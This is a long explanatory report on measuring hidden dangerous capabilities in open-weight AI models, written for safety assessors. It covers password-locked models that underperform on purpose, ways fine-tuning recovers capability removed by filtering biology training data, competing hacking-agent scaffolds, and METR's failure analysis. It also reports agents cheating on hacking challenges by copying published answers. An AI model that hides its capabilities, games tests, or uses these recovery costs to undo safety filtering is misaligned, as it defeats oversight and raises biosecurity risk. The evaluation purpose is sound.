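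The two kinds of chat training fell short partly because they damaged the skill. When Finke and colleagues gave the unlocked model the same training, its score dropped from 71.2% to about 30%. So the training may have removed most of the lock and still left the model performing badly. Questioning the model does not change its weights, so that method must have fallen short for another reason. The similar scores were therefore a coincidence, which was more likely because the test had only 51 of the harder flaws.

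Assessors who don't know the ceiling can still check for this kind of damage by testing whether the training lowers scores on skills the model does not hide, as OpenAI did after its anti-refusal training.

Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that no capability remains hidden, unless at least one of the methods would have found it. On password-locked models, the method most likely to find it is training on good demonstrations of the task itself, and many of them if the answers are short. But assessors often lack good demonstrations of dangerous skills. Trying a method first on a locked model of similar size would show whether the method can recover that kind of skill at all. OpenAI did not do this for gpt-oss, as far as its published accounts show.

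### Whether a locked skill resembles an unused one

The main objection to these experiments is that researchers created the hidden skill artificially. A skill that a model happens to have but never learned to use might be harder to bring out. A locked model was recently trained to give strong answers, so it can still produce them easily, and the fine-tuning that hid them may have changed its behaviour only superficially. Greenblatt and colleagues found some sign of this on two of their four tasks, where training the locked model further on the weak model's poor answers slightly raised its score, even though those answers contained nothing better to learn from.

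The bias could also go the other way. A locked model was trained to answer this kind of question badly, and elicitation has to overcome that training. A model that simply hasn't learned to use a skill has no such training to overcome.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of the objection with models of only 18 million parameters. The task was to apply a series of simple functions to a row of digits, and the weak version left out half of the functions. They locked some models by fine-tuning and trained others from scratch with the lock already in place, so that it was not just added at the end. The models trained from scratch needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the number was still small.

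This reasonably answers the worry that fine-tuned locks are superficial, but only for a toy task. It does not show how unused skills behave, because the models trained from scratch had also practised giving the right answers whenever the password was present. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that their results are more informative about deliberate underperformance than about ordinary elicitation failures, which are the main concern with open-weight models.

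Finke and colleagues argue that password locks are so easy to remove that removing one proves little about an elicitation method. Failure is more informative, because if a method cannot recover a skill from an easy lock, its failure to improve a real model's performance is weak evidence that there is nothing more to elicit.

Most of these experiments also used short questions with a clear right answer. The Decoder notes the same limitation in the 2026 work on weak supervision, which used short, single-step tasks. A model can fall short at many more points during an attack on a computer network or months of laboratory work.

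Greenblatt and colleagues also acknowledge that their method tests whether elicitation finds skills that the right prompt could have brought out, and gives little indication of what an attacker could add with better tools or by teaching the model something new. Every locked model already has the knowledge it needs, whereas gpt-oss may lack some of the biology that OpenAI filtered out of its training data.

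## Models trained on filtered data: measuring recovery against an unfiltered twin

Some developers filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model something new, which may be much harder than removing a password lock.

To measure how much harder filtering makes it to recover dangerous capability, researchers train two models from scratch with the same design, size and amount of training, but leave the hazardous material out of one model's data. They then fine-tune the filtered model on such material and calculate how much of the capability gap with its unfiltered twin this closes. Because the models differ only in their data, the gap before fine-tuning shows how much capability the filter removed. A comparison with an unrelated model, such as o4-mini in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, cannot isolate the filter's effect.

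A twin costs as much to train as the original, so the published examples are far smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

### Filtered language models

*Deep Ignorance*, a study by the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used language models with 6.9 billion parameters. One model trained on all the data. For another, a strong filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list of specialised biology terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker filter let some of these documents back in during the last stage.

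The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless. The original questions are easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the team gave the model each option separately and checked which one it assigned the highest probability.

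| Before fine-tuning | Multiple choice (%) | Answers rated separately (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| Weaker filter | 34.0 | 26.8 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 |

Filtering hardly affected general ability. The models averaged between 55% and 58% on four general tests, with the unfiltered twin in the middle.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific text about related subjects. The models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (words or parts of words), whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pre-training within a few hundred steps. Circuit-breaking, the method that made some password locks hard to remove, failed quickly here, even when the fine-tuning text had nothing to do with biology. That unrelated text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This suggests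 that circuit-breaking had only hidden the knowledge, while the filtered models had little hidden knowledge to uncover.

### Whether the language models had reached a ceiling

The team's small budget ended at 10,000 steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one such run at about $50. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, which would pay for thousands of these runs.

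Maiwald and colleagues also read the result less favourably. They cite 10,000 steps as the most training needed to recover the lost performance, not as how long the models resisted fine-tuning. If they are right, the filtered models had roughly caught up with their unfiltered twin's original scores by the end of fine-tuning.

*Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. The team expects attackers to be limited more by the supply of good data than by the number of steps. Making the WMDP questions and the accompanying documents cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous documents would probably be harder to assemble. But the team does not know how the effort spent on a collection relates to the damage that fine-tuning on it can do. And once somebody shares a finished collection,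 the cost of making it no longer limits other attackers.

The attack covered only part of what an attacker could do. The team reports the average of four runs, but an attacker would keep the best one. All four runs continued training on scientific text, without reinforcement learning or practice on questions. An attacker who has the documents can also put them in the prompt. When the team gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, they did well, and no defence held up when the team combined such passages with fine-tuning. The team notes that a person could often read the passage without the model's help. It describes its attacks as giving only a lower bound on the worst case.

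The strong filter opened a gap of only 7.6 points on the multiple-choice test, so an error of one point changes the share of the gap recovered by 13 percentage points. Scores can also rise without any gain in knowledge. The team had another model rewrite biology papers to make them false, and training on these often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the text made the models better at guessing.

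### Protein models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters

Maiwald and colleagues compared protein language models trained on filtered data with unfiltered twins. These models represent a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learn by predicting hidden letters. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, just under 5% of the training sequences. The team counted a filtered model as recovered when fine-tuning on the missing viral sequences brought it level with the unfiltered twin of the same size.

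The table gives the results for filling in hidden letters under that filter. The gap is the extra prediction error on viral proteins, in nats, a standard unit for such errors. The costs are for bacterial and unclassified viruses, at the team's assumed price of $4 an hour for an H100 processor.

| Parameters | Gap to the twin before fine-tuning | Computing cost of closing it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.01 | under $0.15 |
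| 35 million | 0.02 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.09 | $0.96–1.45 |
| 650 million | 0.16 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 0.26 | $47–79 |

The gap widens with size because the unfiltered models improve faster as they grow. An assessor who trains small twins to save money can therefore underestimate it. On a second task, predicting how mutations affect a protein, filtering out viral proteins made no statistically significant difference in models of up to 150 million parameters. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements by 0.124.

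Fine-tuning restored this second skill in the largest model for roughly $16 to $23. Recovery was good on average but uneven. Of 45 sets of measurements on viral proteins, at most two ended more than 0.05 below the twin's correlation, the worst by 0.136. Filtering had also affected some viruses much more than others. Retroviruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's loss in filling in letters, so the average is a poor guide to how filtering affected the others.

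The team trained each model only once, and for less time than the original models of this design. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when pre-training stopped, so a fully trained model might take more fine-tuning to restore. But the team tried only one kind of fine-tuning, and attacks that take less effort may exist. The estimates of an attacker's effort leave out finding and preparing the data, which the team considers reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. None of the tests measures the ability to cause harm.

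### Genome models without a twin

Two studies from 2025 fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA. Its developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. Evo 2 has no unfiltered twin, so neither study could measure how much of the lost capability fine-tuning recovered.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the model on 110 genomes of harmful human viruses and tested it on 12 others. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of letters the model is choosing between at each position. The median on the test viruses fell from 3.83 to 3.55, still not far from the 4 that blind guessing among DNA's four letters would give. A control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73, and the difference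 between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant. The first model reached 2.16 on the 110 genomes it had trained on, so most of what it learned did not carry over to other viruses.

Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could pick out mutations that help the Covid virus escape antibodies. It scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a specialised tool scored 0.8. The team had shortened the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have lowered its score.

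Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found a larger effect. The correlation between Evo 2's predictions and the measured effects of mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 28.9 hours of H100 time, or about $116 at $4 an hour. This brought Evo 2 close to ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. But ESM 2 differs from Evo 2 in much more than its data, and Maiwald and colleagues note that ESM 2 does relatively poorly on viral proteins, so an unfiltered Evo 2 might have scored well above it.

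Wei and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activity without fine-tuning Evo 2. This method scored 0.159, which they take as a sign that Evo 2 had acquired the knowledge despite the filter. The same method scored about 0.10 with a Llama language model that had no training on DNA, so a good part of the result may come from the laboratory measurements used to fit the statistical model.

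### What could explain the different results

Filtering appears to have withstood fine-tuning in the language models but not in the protein models. Part of the difference may be that the language-model team stopped fine-tuning earlier. Each fine-tuning run on the language models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 13 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations), using a common estimate of six calculations per parameter per token. The largest protein model had still not caught up with its unfiltered twin after 14 exaFLOPs, but it had by 24.

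Access to the missing data is the explanation with the most support. The protein team gave its models back all the viral sequences that the filter had removed. The language team used a separate collection of documents, and its filter had removed far more text than that collection contained. If the removed documents were of average length, they came to about 42 billion tokens in the main training stage, and fine-tuning supplied less than 1% of that amount. (The comparison exaggerates the shortage, because the filter deliberately removed a lot of harmless biology too.)

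When Wei and colleagues held out one species of virus and trained Evo 2 on others of the same genus, perplexity on the missing species fell to the level of ordinary DNA in less than an hour of processor time. When they held out a whole genus, perplexity fell by about 20% in one family of viruses and did not fall significantly in another. An attacker therefore seems to need data on close relatives of the target. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them, since they can fine-tune an open model on public data.

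The choice of measure can also change the result for a single model. The largest protein model recovered its ability to predict mutations with about a third of the computing it needed to recover its ability to fill in letters. In the language models, tampering with internal activity raised scores on the multiple-choice test but not when the team rated each answer separately. Knowing general patterns that many sequences share also helps a model fill in letters, whereas answering a question about one fact requires knowing that fact. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works best against precise knowledge that appears in few documents.

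The type of model may matter too, but nobody has tested this separately. That would require giving language and protein models a similar share of their missing data, then testing them in comparable ways. The trend with model size doesn't show whether type matters either. Larger protein models needed more fine-tuning relative to their pre-training, but Maiwald and colleagues point out that an earlier study of GPT-2 language models found the opposite.

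### Why a fine-tuned model can pass its twin

The unfiltered twin learned about viruses as a small part of its general training, while the fine-tuned model has just had concentrated practice. It can therefore end up ahead. On 16 sets of mutation measurements, the largest filtered protein model started 0.154 below its twin and finished 0.066 above it, so the gap recovered was

(0.154 + 0.066) / 0.154 = 143%.

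An attacker could also fine-tune the twin, which changes the score the filtered model is compared against. In another experiment, Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original twin. When they gave the twin the same training, it improved too, and the gap between the two models shrank by only 22%, from 0.116 to 0.091. The 22% figure is the better measure of the filter's remaining effect because it compares two models with the same fine-tuning.

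The team also gave the unfiltered twin and the filtered model that had recovered on the missing viral sequences identical further training on measurements from viral and non-viral proteins. The two models' scores on viral proteins then differed by at most 0.001. On this task, the filter no longer limited what an attacker could do, though an attacker might still be able to reach much higher performance than either model showed.

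If the filtered model still scores lower than its unfiltered twin after fine-tuning, its size and design cannot be the reason, because the twin shares both. The fine-tuning has therefore not brought out all the capability available to an attacker who can get enough of the missing data.

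## Independent teams on the same cyber tasks: how much the next attempt adds

Most assessors can't afford an unfiltered twin, but they can ask another team to attempt the same task. If several teams work separately and get similar scores, a new team will probably struggle to do much better. If each new team beats the last, the best score is still some way below what the model can reach. OpenAI had no such evidence for gpt-oss, because a single team produced its cyber scores and METR's review repeated none of the training. Most published comparisons use hacking tasks, partly because a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded.

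### Two contests open to outsiders

Early tests of AI hacking skill often gave scores that were far too low. On InterCode-CTF, a set of challenges for high school students, the original study reported scores of up to 40% with GPT-4o. Palisade Research later reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of work on the scaffold. Google's Project Zero made simple changes to the agent and raised success rates from 5% to 100% on one part of Meta's CyberSecEval 2 and from 24% to 76% on another. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) cites both cases as reasons not to rely on one team's estimate.

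Palisade therefore opened two hacking contests to AI teams in March 2025, both run with the contest company Hack The Box. AI vs. Humans lasted 48 hours and had a prize pool of $7,500. Agents could solve its 20 challenges without connecting to another machine. Cyber Apocalypse, a large annual competition, followed a week later with 62 challenges that were more varied.

| Agent | Entered by | AI vs. Humans (of 20) | Cyber Apocalypse (of 62) |
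|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Startup | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | Frontier AI lab | 19 | did not enter |
| Imperturbable | Individual | 19 | did not enter |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | Individual | 14 | did not enter |
| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 2 |
| Aider | Palisade | did not enter | 3 |

Palisade set the difficulty of the first contest so that React&Plan, its own earlier agent, would solve about half the challenges. React&Plan solved 14, and four other agents solved 19 each. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their agent and Imperturbable's spent 17, while Palisade's Claude Code was an off-the-shelf product with a prompt for hacking contests. The contest was too easy to separate these agents, so their equal scores don't show a common ceiling. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), AI solved all but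 one of the challenges.

A week later, CAI solved four times as many challenges as Claude Code. Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade's scaffolds were not built to interact with outside machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. About 20 challenges did not require this, so this limitation may not be the only reason for the low scores. CAI came 859th of 8,129 registered teams, ahead of about 89% of them, or 78% of those that solved at least one challenge.

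Petrov and Volkov credit crowdsourcing for the surprisingly high scores in the first contest. But Palisade's own Claude Code did as well as any outsider, so a second in-house attempt would have been enough to correct the estimate. The second contest is better evidence for using outsiders, though only one entered. The report doesn't list the model behind each agent, so some of the differences in score may come from the models rather than how well the teams used them.

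### What eight hours of computing bought

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how far a small budget could improve a single open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, with an existing scaffold. They assumed an attacker with eight hours on an H100 processor, costing less than $36, and no help from experts or stronger models. They split InterCode-CTF into 54 challenges for development and 36 for testing, and compared five ways of using this budget.

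| Change | Trains the model? | Cost or limit | Effect on the test challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | No | Up to 33 attempts in 8 hours | Large gain, smaller with each attempt |
| Longer attempts | No | 2.5 hours for 40 rounds of commands | Gain up to 40 rounds, none beyond |
| Revising the task prompt after each failure | No | Up to 15 revisions in 8 hours | Largest gain |
| Redesigning the agent's workflow | No | About 2 hours per redesign | Higher single-attempt score, but noisy progress |
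| Training on the model's own successes | Yes | 7.1 hours | Higher score for one or several attempts |

The best gain was more than 40% of the starting score of 0.58, which puts the final score above 0.81. The starting score is the success rate for a single attempt, while the final score allows many, so some of the gain comes from retrying. OpenAI's pass@12 scores for gpt-oss already included that benefit. But revising the prompt did better than plain retrying, so pass@k alone would still have understated what this attacker could do.

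Training was also effective, but it used most of the budget. Wei and colleagues collected 33 successful runs on the development challenges and fine-tuned the model on them for five passes. Ten passes made the model's attempts more alike, which lowered its score when it had many tries. An attacker with the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed could afford far more training and still pay for retries, so the ranking of methods at $36 may not hold at that budget.

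The ranking also depends on the target, since a live system may lock an attacker out after a few failures. Training, a better workflow or a longer attempt matters more when the attacker has only one chance.

Wei and colleagues ask assessors to keep increasing the number and length of attempts until scores stop rising, and to show that they have stopped. This is hard to do. Their own scores levelled off at 40 rounds, but a better scaffold might have moved that plateau. The agent often repeated the same command, and long runs filled the model's context window because the scaffold did not always trim old material.

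Later tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular suggest that this can happen. Each team tested models on its own private set of tasks, with much larger token budgets and a way to condense the history of a long run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that both teams saw scores keep rising, especially with models released from November 2025. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, at an average cost of about $10 per run. Because the two teams used different tasks, a quirk of one test set is unlikely to explain the result. However, they condensed history in similar ways, and AISI says it cannot separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

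### When a second team beat the first

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have reportedly used scaffolds to get more cyber capability out of some models than pre-release tests measured. Several 2026 studies give figures for one model in different teams' scaffolds.

In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold that rewrites parts of itself after each failed attempt. They tested it with four models on 200 competition challenges from New York University and on two smaller benchmarks. With Kimi-K2.5 on the university challenges, their simple starting agent solved 38.6% in four attempts and 39.6% in 16. Agents that two other teams had designed for these challenges solved 35.4% and 42.2%. The self-rewriting scaffold solved 54.7% with no training and at most 16 attempts per challenge.

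An assessor who plotted the starting agent's score against the number of attempts would have seen it level off after four and might have reported saturation. Across all models and benchmarks, going from four attempts to 16 added an average of 1.4 percentage points, while changing the scaffold added another 13.6.

The comparison with the other teams' agents is less fair. Fan and colleagues ran those agents themselves and gave them four attempts per challenge, while CyberEvolver got up to 16. The agents' designers might have tuned them better for these models. The comparison with 16 attempts by the starting agent is fairer, although CyberEvolver also used the model between attempts to diagnose failures and revise the scaffold.

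Another comparison uses CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real software flaws. *OpenSage* (2026) reports the two GPT-5 scores below, and *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports the GPT-5.5 scores.

| Scaffold | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 39.4 |
| OpenSage | GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 60.2 |
| OpenAI Codex | GPT-5.5 | 64.9 |
| OpenAI Codex with a skill for submitting answers | GPT-5.5 | 83.5 |
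| OpenAI Daybreak | GPT-5.5 | 85.6 |
| NVIDIA's agent | GPT-5.5 | 86.8 |

OpenSage beat OpenHands by 21 points even with GPT-5 set to reason less. With GPT-5.5, the top three scores are within 3.3 points of each other, and NVIDIA's lead over OpenAI's own Daybreak could be chance. These close scores are better evidence of levelling off, because two companies built the scaffolds. But an assessor who had tried only plain Codex would have been 22 points short.

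Scaffolds don't always make this much difference. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three scaffolds on difficult coding tasks with seven models. Each scaffold came first with at least one model, but their average scores across all seven did not differ. According to the study, many claimed gains come from single runs, without repeats to measure how much scores vary by chance. Hacking may differ from coding, but a scaffold that raises one model's cyber score might not raise another's.

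A second team's higher score may also come from cheating. *CTFusion* (2026) tested D-CIPHER, the scaffold that scored 42.2% in Fan and colleagues' comparison, on the same university challenges but with other models. With web access, its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. In 63, the agent had copied the answer from an outside source, and in the other eight it had used a published solution. Assessors need to read the logs before they treat a higher score as proof that the first team missed something.

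The scaffold can also change how models compare. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it described the model's cyber skills as comparable to its predecessors'. Irregular, which evaluated GPT-5 with OpenAI, found it smarter than earlier models but not a dependable hacking tool. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, put GPT-5 into its own platform, and *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that this doubled the performance of XBOW's agent. XBOW had a commercial reason to publicise the result, but it also used different tasks, so both accounts may be accurate. If so, models that look alike in a simple scaffold can differ greatly in a good one, which is a problem for comparisons that used basic scaffolds, such as OpenAI's between gpt-oss and o3.

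### Calculating the expected best score

Suppose that several teams have tried and an assessor wants to know how much each attempt was worth. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, derived a formula for a similar problem, in which researchers train a model many times with different settings and keep the best version. Put the N recorded scores in rising order, from v₁ to v_N. The expected best of n attempts is then

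E(n) = the sum over i of v_i × [(i/N)^n − ((i−1)/N)^n]

To see why, suppose n scores are drawn at random from the list, with repeats allowed. The chance that one draw is no higher than v_i is i/N, so the chance that all n are no higher is (i/N)^n. Subtracting the chance that all n are no higher than the next-lower score gives the chance that v_i is the best. The formula multiplies each score by its chance of being the best and adds up the results.

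Take five invented scores: 41, 44, 46, 47 and 52. For one attempt, each has a weight of 1/5, and the expected best is their average, 46.0. For two attempts, the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25:

(41 × 1 + 44 × 3 + 46 × 5 + 47 × 7 + 52 × 9) / 25 = 48.0

For five attempts it is 50.3. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this method's estimates are too low on average, because it can draw the same score twice. The paper proposed drawing without repeats instead.

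| Attempts | Expected best, repeats allowed | Gain from the last attempt | Expected best, no repeats | Gain from the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0 | – | 46.0 | – |
| 2 | 48.0 | 2.0 | 48.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 1.1 | 49.9 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 49.8 | 0.7 | 51.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 50.3 | 0.5 | 52.0 | 1.0 |

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepted the proof but still recommended the original formula. In their simulations, its estimates were closer to the truth on average because they varied less from sample to sample. That is a good reason to use it when overestimates and underestimates do equal harm, but for an assessor deciding whether to release a model, underestimating an attacker is worse. In this example, the original formula also gives the fifth attempt half the value that the other version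 gives it, which makes the curve look closer to saturation.

### What the formula leaves out

Neither version can give an answer above 52, the best score on the list. As n increases, the original formula's curve flattens toward 52, even if someone could reach 80. Dodge and colleagues make no claim about results beyond the number of trials run.

A simpler calculation gives the chance that a later attempt will beat the best score, though not by how much. If all the attempts are independent, equally likely to succeed and never tie, the sixth has a one-in-six chance of being the best so far. With m more attempts after the first N, the chance that at least one sets a new record is m/(N + m). If ten attackers are as good as the five assessors, the chance that at least one of them beats the best score of 52 is 10/15, or 67%. An open-weight model could attract many more than ten attackers.

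This calculation and the formula assume the attempts are independent. Teams that share data, scaffolds or ideas tend to miss the same things. If three of the five teams used the same method and were bound to get almost the same score, the five teams count as only three independent attempts. The chance that the next independent team sets a record then rises from one in six to one in four.

Palisade's results at Cyber Apocalypse show how misleading such attempts can be. Its three agents solved 2, 3 and 5 challenges, and all were held back by scaffolds that weren't built to work with outside machines. From these scores, the original formula gives an expected best of 3.3 for one attempt and 4.4 for three. The curve rises slowly, with no indication that another team's agent would solve 20.

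### The conditions for a fair attempt

A higher score from a second team is informative even if the test was unfair, as long as the team did not cheat and stayed within the attacker's means. Fairness matters more when the second team does no better, because that result is evidence of saturation only if the team had a real chance of beating the first score.

The teams should have the same model, tasks, tools and computing budget. To test what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning, the teams also need the model's weights and equivalent training data. A team that has access to the model only through a chat interface can test prompts and scaffolds but can't say much about fine-tuning.

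The teams also need enough time. Palisade took five weeks to reach 92% on InterCode-CTF, and a team with two days might have concluded that the model was much weaker. It would help to report the hours each team spent, since a low score after 17 hours is weaker evidence that the model can do no better than the same score after 500 hours. Differences in time spent also break the formula's assumption that the attempts are alike.

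A reward for a high score matters because a team paid a fixed fee has little reason to continue after matching the previous result. The reward also has to appeal to skilled teams. Palisade expected publicity to attract nine startups that specialise in AI hacking, but none accepted its invitation. Petrov and Volkov suggest that these companies had private customers or other ways to prove themselves. Only two of the 14 groups Palisade invited took part, and the other three outside teams, including CAI's, approached Palisade.

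Finally, teams should not see each other's results before they finish. A team that knows the best score so far may stop once it matches that score, and one that knows the winning method may make small changes to it instead of trying something else. Either would bring the scores closer together and make the teams seem closer to the model's maximum capability than they are. But real attackers learn from published work, so strict separation could underestimate what they can do. Assessors could first keep the teams separate to see how much their results differ, then let them share everything and try to beat the best score.

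### Prize competitions and commissioned teams

Prize competitions can cost the organiser very little. Even if CAI had won the whole $7,500, it would have earned only $15 an hour for its 500 hours. Its developers presumably had other reasons for taking part, such as improving their own software. Petrov and Volkov suggest adding AI tracks to some of the hundreds of hacking contests held every year, which already have challenges and human competitors. Commissioned teams expect payment for their time, but the organiser can choose them for their skill and require them to try a particular method, such as fine-tuning.

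Challenges from public contests are also hard to reuse, because once they and their solutions are online, later models can find them on the web or learn them in training. A commissioned team can keep its tasks private and reuse them. Irregular did this when it tested Beam, a model from the company Reflection. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), average success rates on individual tasks ranged from 43% to 60% depending on the category, but Beam completed none of the longer scenarios. Irregular concluded that the model, "in its tested form", did not materially change the threat. That conclusion does not cover what further training or a better scaffold would do.

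Such results are harder for outsiders to check because they are private, and the teams are less independent because the market is small. Irregular, for example, has tested models for OpenAI and Reflection and worked with AISI on the study of larger budgets. If the same few firms do most of the commissioned testing, they will probably use similar methods, and hiring another of them may add less than one would expect from the number of teams.

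The danger of a prize competition depends on the field. Paying strangers to solve artificial hacking challenges adds little risk, since people already practise these skills in public. A public prize for the most dangerous biology model would encourage people to collect hazardous data and develop training recipes, which they would keep afterwards. For biology, a small group of vetted teams working under secure conditions is safer. The organiser can still pay a bonus for the highest score and keep the teams apart until all have finished.

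## Reading the remaining failures: METR's division into real and spurious

If a second team gets a higher score, the first team missed something, but a similar score doesn't explain why the model still fails. An assessor can look for the reasons in transcripts of the failed runs, which record each step the model took. If any of the failures are spurious, meaning that an attacker could easily fix them, the measured score is too low.

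METR (2024) turned this idea into a procedure in its example guidelines for capability elicitation. The procedure is meant to estimate what a moderate amount of further work could bring out, without making the assessor do all that work. The assessor gives the model basic fine-tuning and good tools, reads the runs that still fail, and corrects the score for failures that would be easy to fix. METR designed the guidelines for tests of autonomous action, but suggests in the accompanying protocol (METR, 2024) that they could help with any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities.

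### Three kinds of failure

| Kind | Definition | Harmless examples | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A little training, a scaffold change or a bug fix would remove it, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks | The software cuts off part of the instructions; the model refuses; it submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
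| Real | No obvious fix, and no telling whether more elicitation would help | The model misunderstands a difficult concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in a long task | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix that kind of failure beforehand |
| Tradeoff | Easy to fix for one task, but the fix may do harm on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget; the browser can't read one unusual website | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it beforehand and accept what remains |

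Bugs always count as spurious, and there can be many of them. In the project described in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a network outage left 109 pieces of work marked as failed, and eight other "failures" had invalid inputs. Refusals also count as spurious, so METR asked OpenAI to separate them from inability in the gpt-oss results.

Bad habits are harder to tell from inability. METR suggests that a spurious habit recurs and mostly errs in one direction. For example, a little training could correct a model that always assumes its tasks will be easy, whereas a model that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates the budget a plan needs is just judging badly. By these definitions, several faults that OpenAI listed in gpt-oss's cyber runs, such as badly formatted tool inputs and giving up too soon, were spurious failures or tradeoffs.

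An attacker could fix some failures that METR doesn't count as spurious. One who cares about only one kind of task can fix a tradeoff as easily as a spurious failure. Some real failures may also be fixable. METR counts missing expertise as a real failure, but an attacker who has the right documents can train the model on them. An assessor testing an open-weight model should therefore count tradeoffs as fixable and ask what resources an attacker would need to fix each real failure.

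### The procedure

The assessor starts with a set of development tasks and fixes the main causes of failure until no spurious failures remain and every major type of failure has been dealt with, or at least the top five if new types keep appearing. The assessor then runs a separate set of test tasks, reads every run that fell short of the best possible score, and writes down why it did. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Beth Barnes of METR said this kind of preparation was one difference between METR's protocol and an ordinary benchmark, which is usually just a dataset.

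Finally, the assessor declares that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better. METR suggests checking the declaration later by having another team try. It also suggests, as an optional step, testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which should end up with the same score as if it had never been locked.

METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it published them, it had not run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as expected. In its guide to autonomy evaluations, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do this much elicitation within a month, but warned that finding and correcting failures in the final test could take a lot of work.

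### How METR has applied it

METR reports most of its results as time horizons. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour has a predicted 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert an hour.

METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) gives that open-weight model a time horizon of about 30 minutes. The model often repeated the same failed action, invented the output of its tools and made simple arithmetic errors. METR suspected that the model had little training as an agent and thought that basic training of this kind might improve it significantly, but elsewhere in the report speculated that such training wouldn't significantly change the results. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes similar faults in R1, which had a time horizon of about 35 minutes. Less than a week of work on the scaffold had noticeably improved R1's score on the development tasks.

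Many of these failures look spurious under the 2024 guidelines. METR's typical examples of spurious failures include repetitive behaviour, formatting mistakes and too little training for agency, and it asks assessors to do at least basic fine-tuning. For the DeepSeek tests, METR describes only changes to the scaffold. The two horizons therefore leave out any gain from ordinary fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights could do. Neither report gives the number of failed runs METR read or the share it judged spurious.

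METR came closest to giving such figures in November 2025, when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a closed coding model from OpenAI. METR reviewed "many" failed runs by an earlier version of the model. Some failures seemed genuine. Others came from faulty tasks, which were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent lacked. METR identified seven such tasks and recalculated the horizon without them:

- With all tasks, the horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes.
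- Without the seven faulty tasks, it was 3 hours 28 minutes, an increase of 28%.

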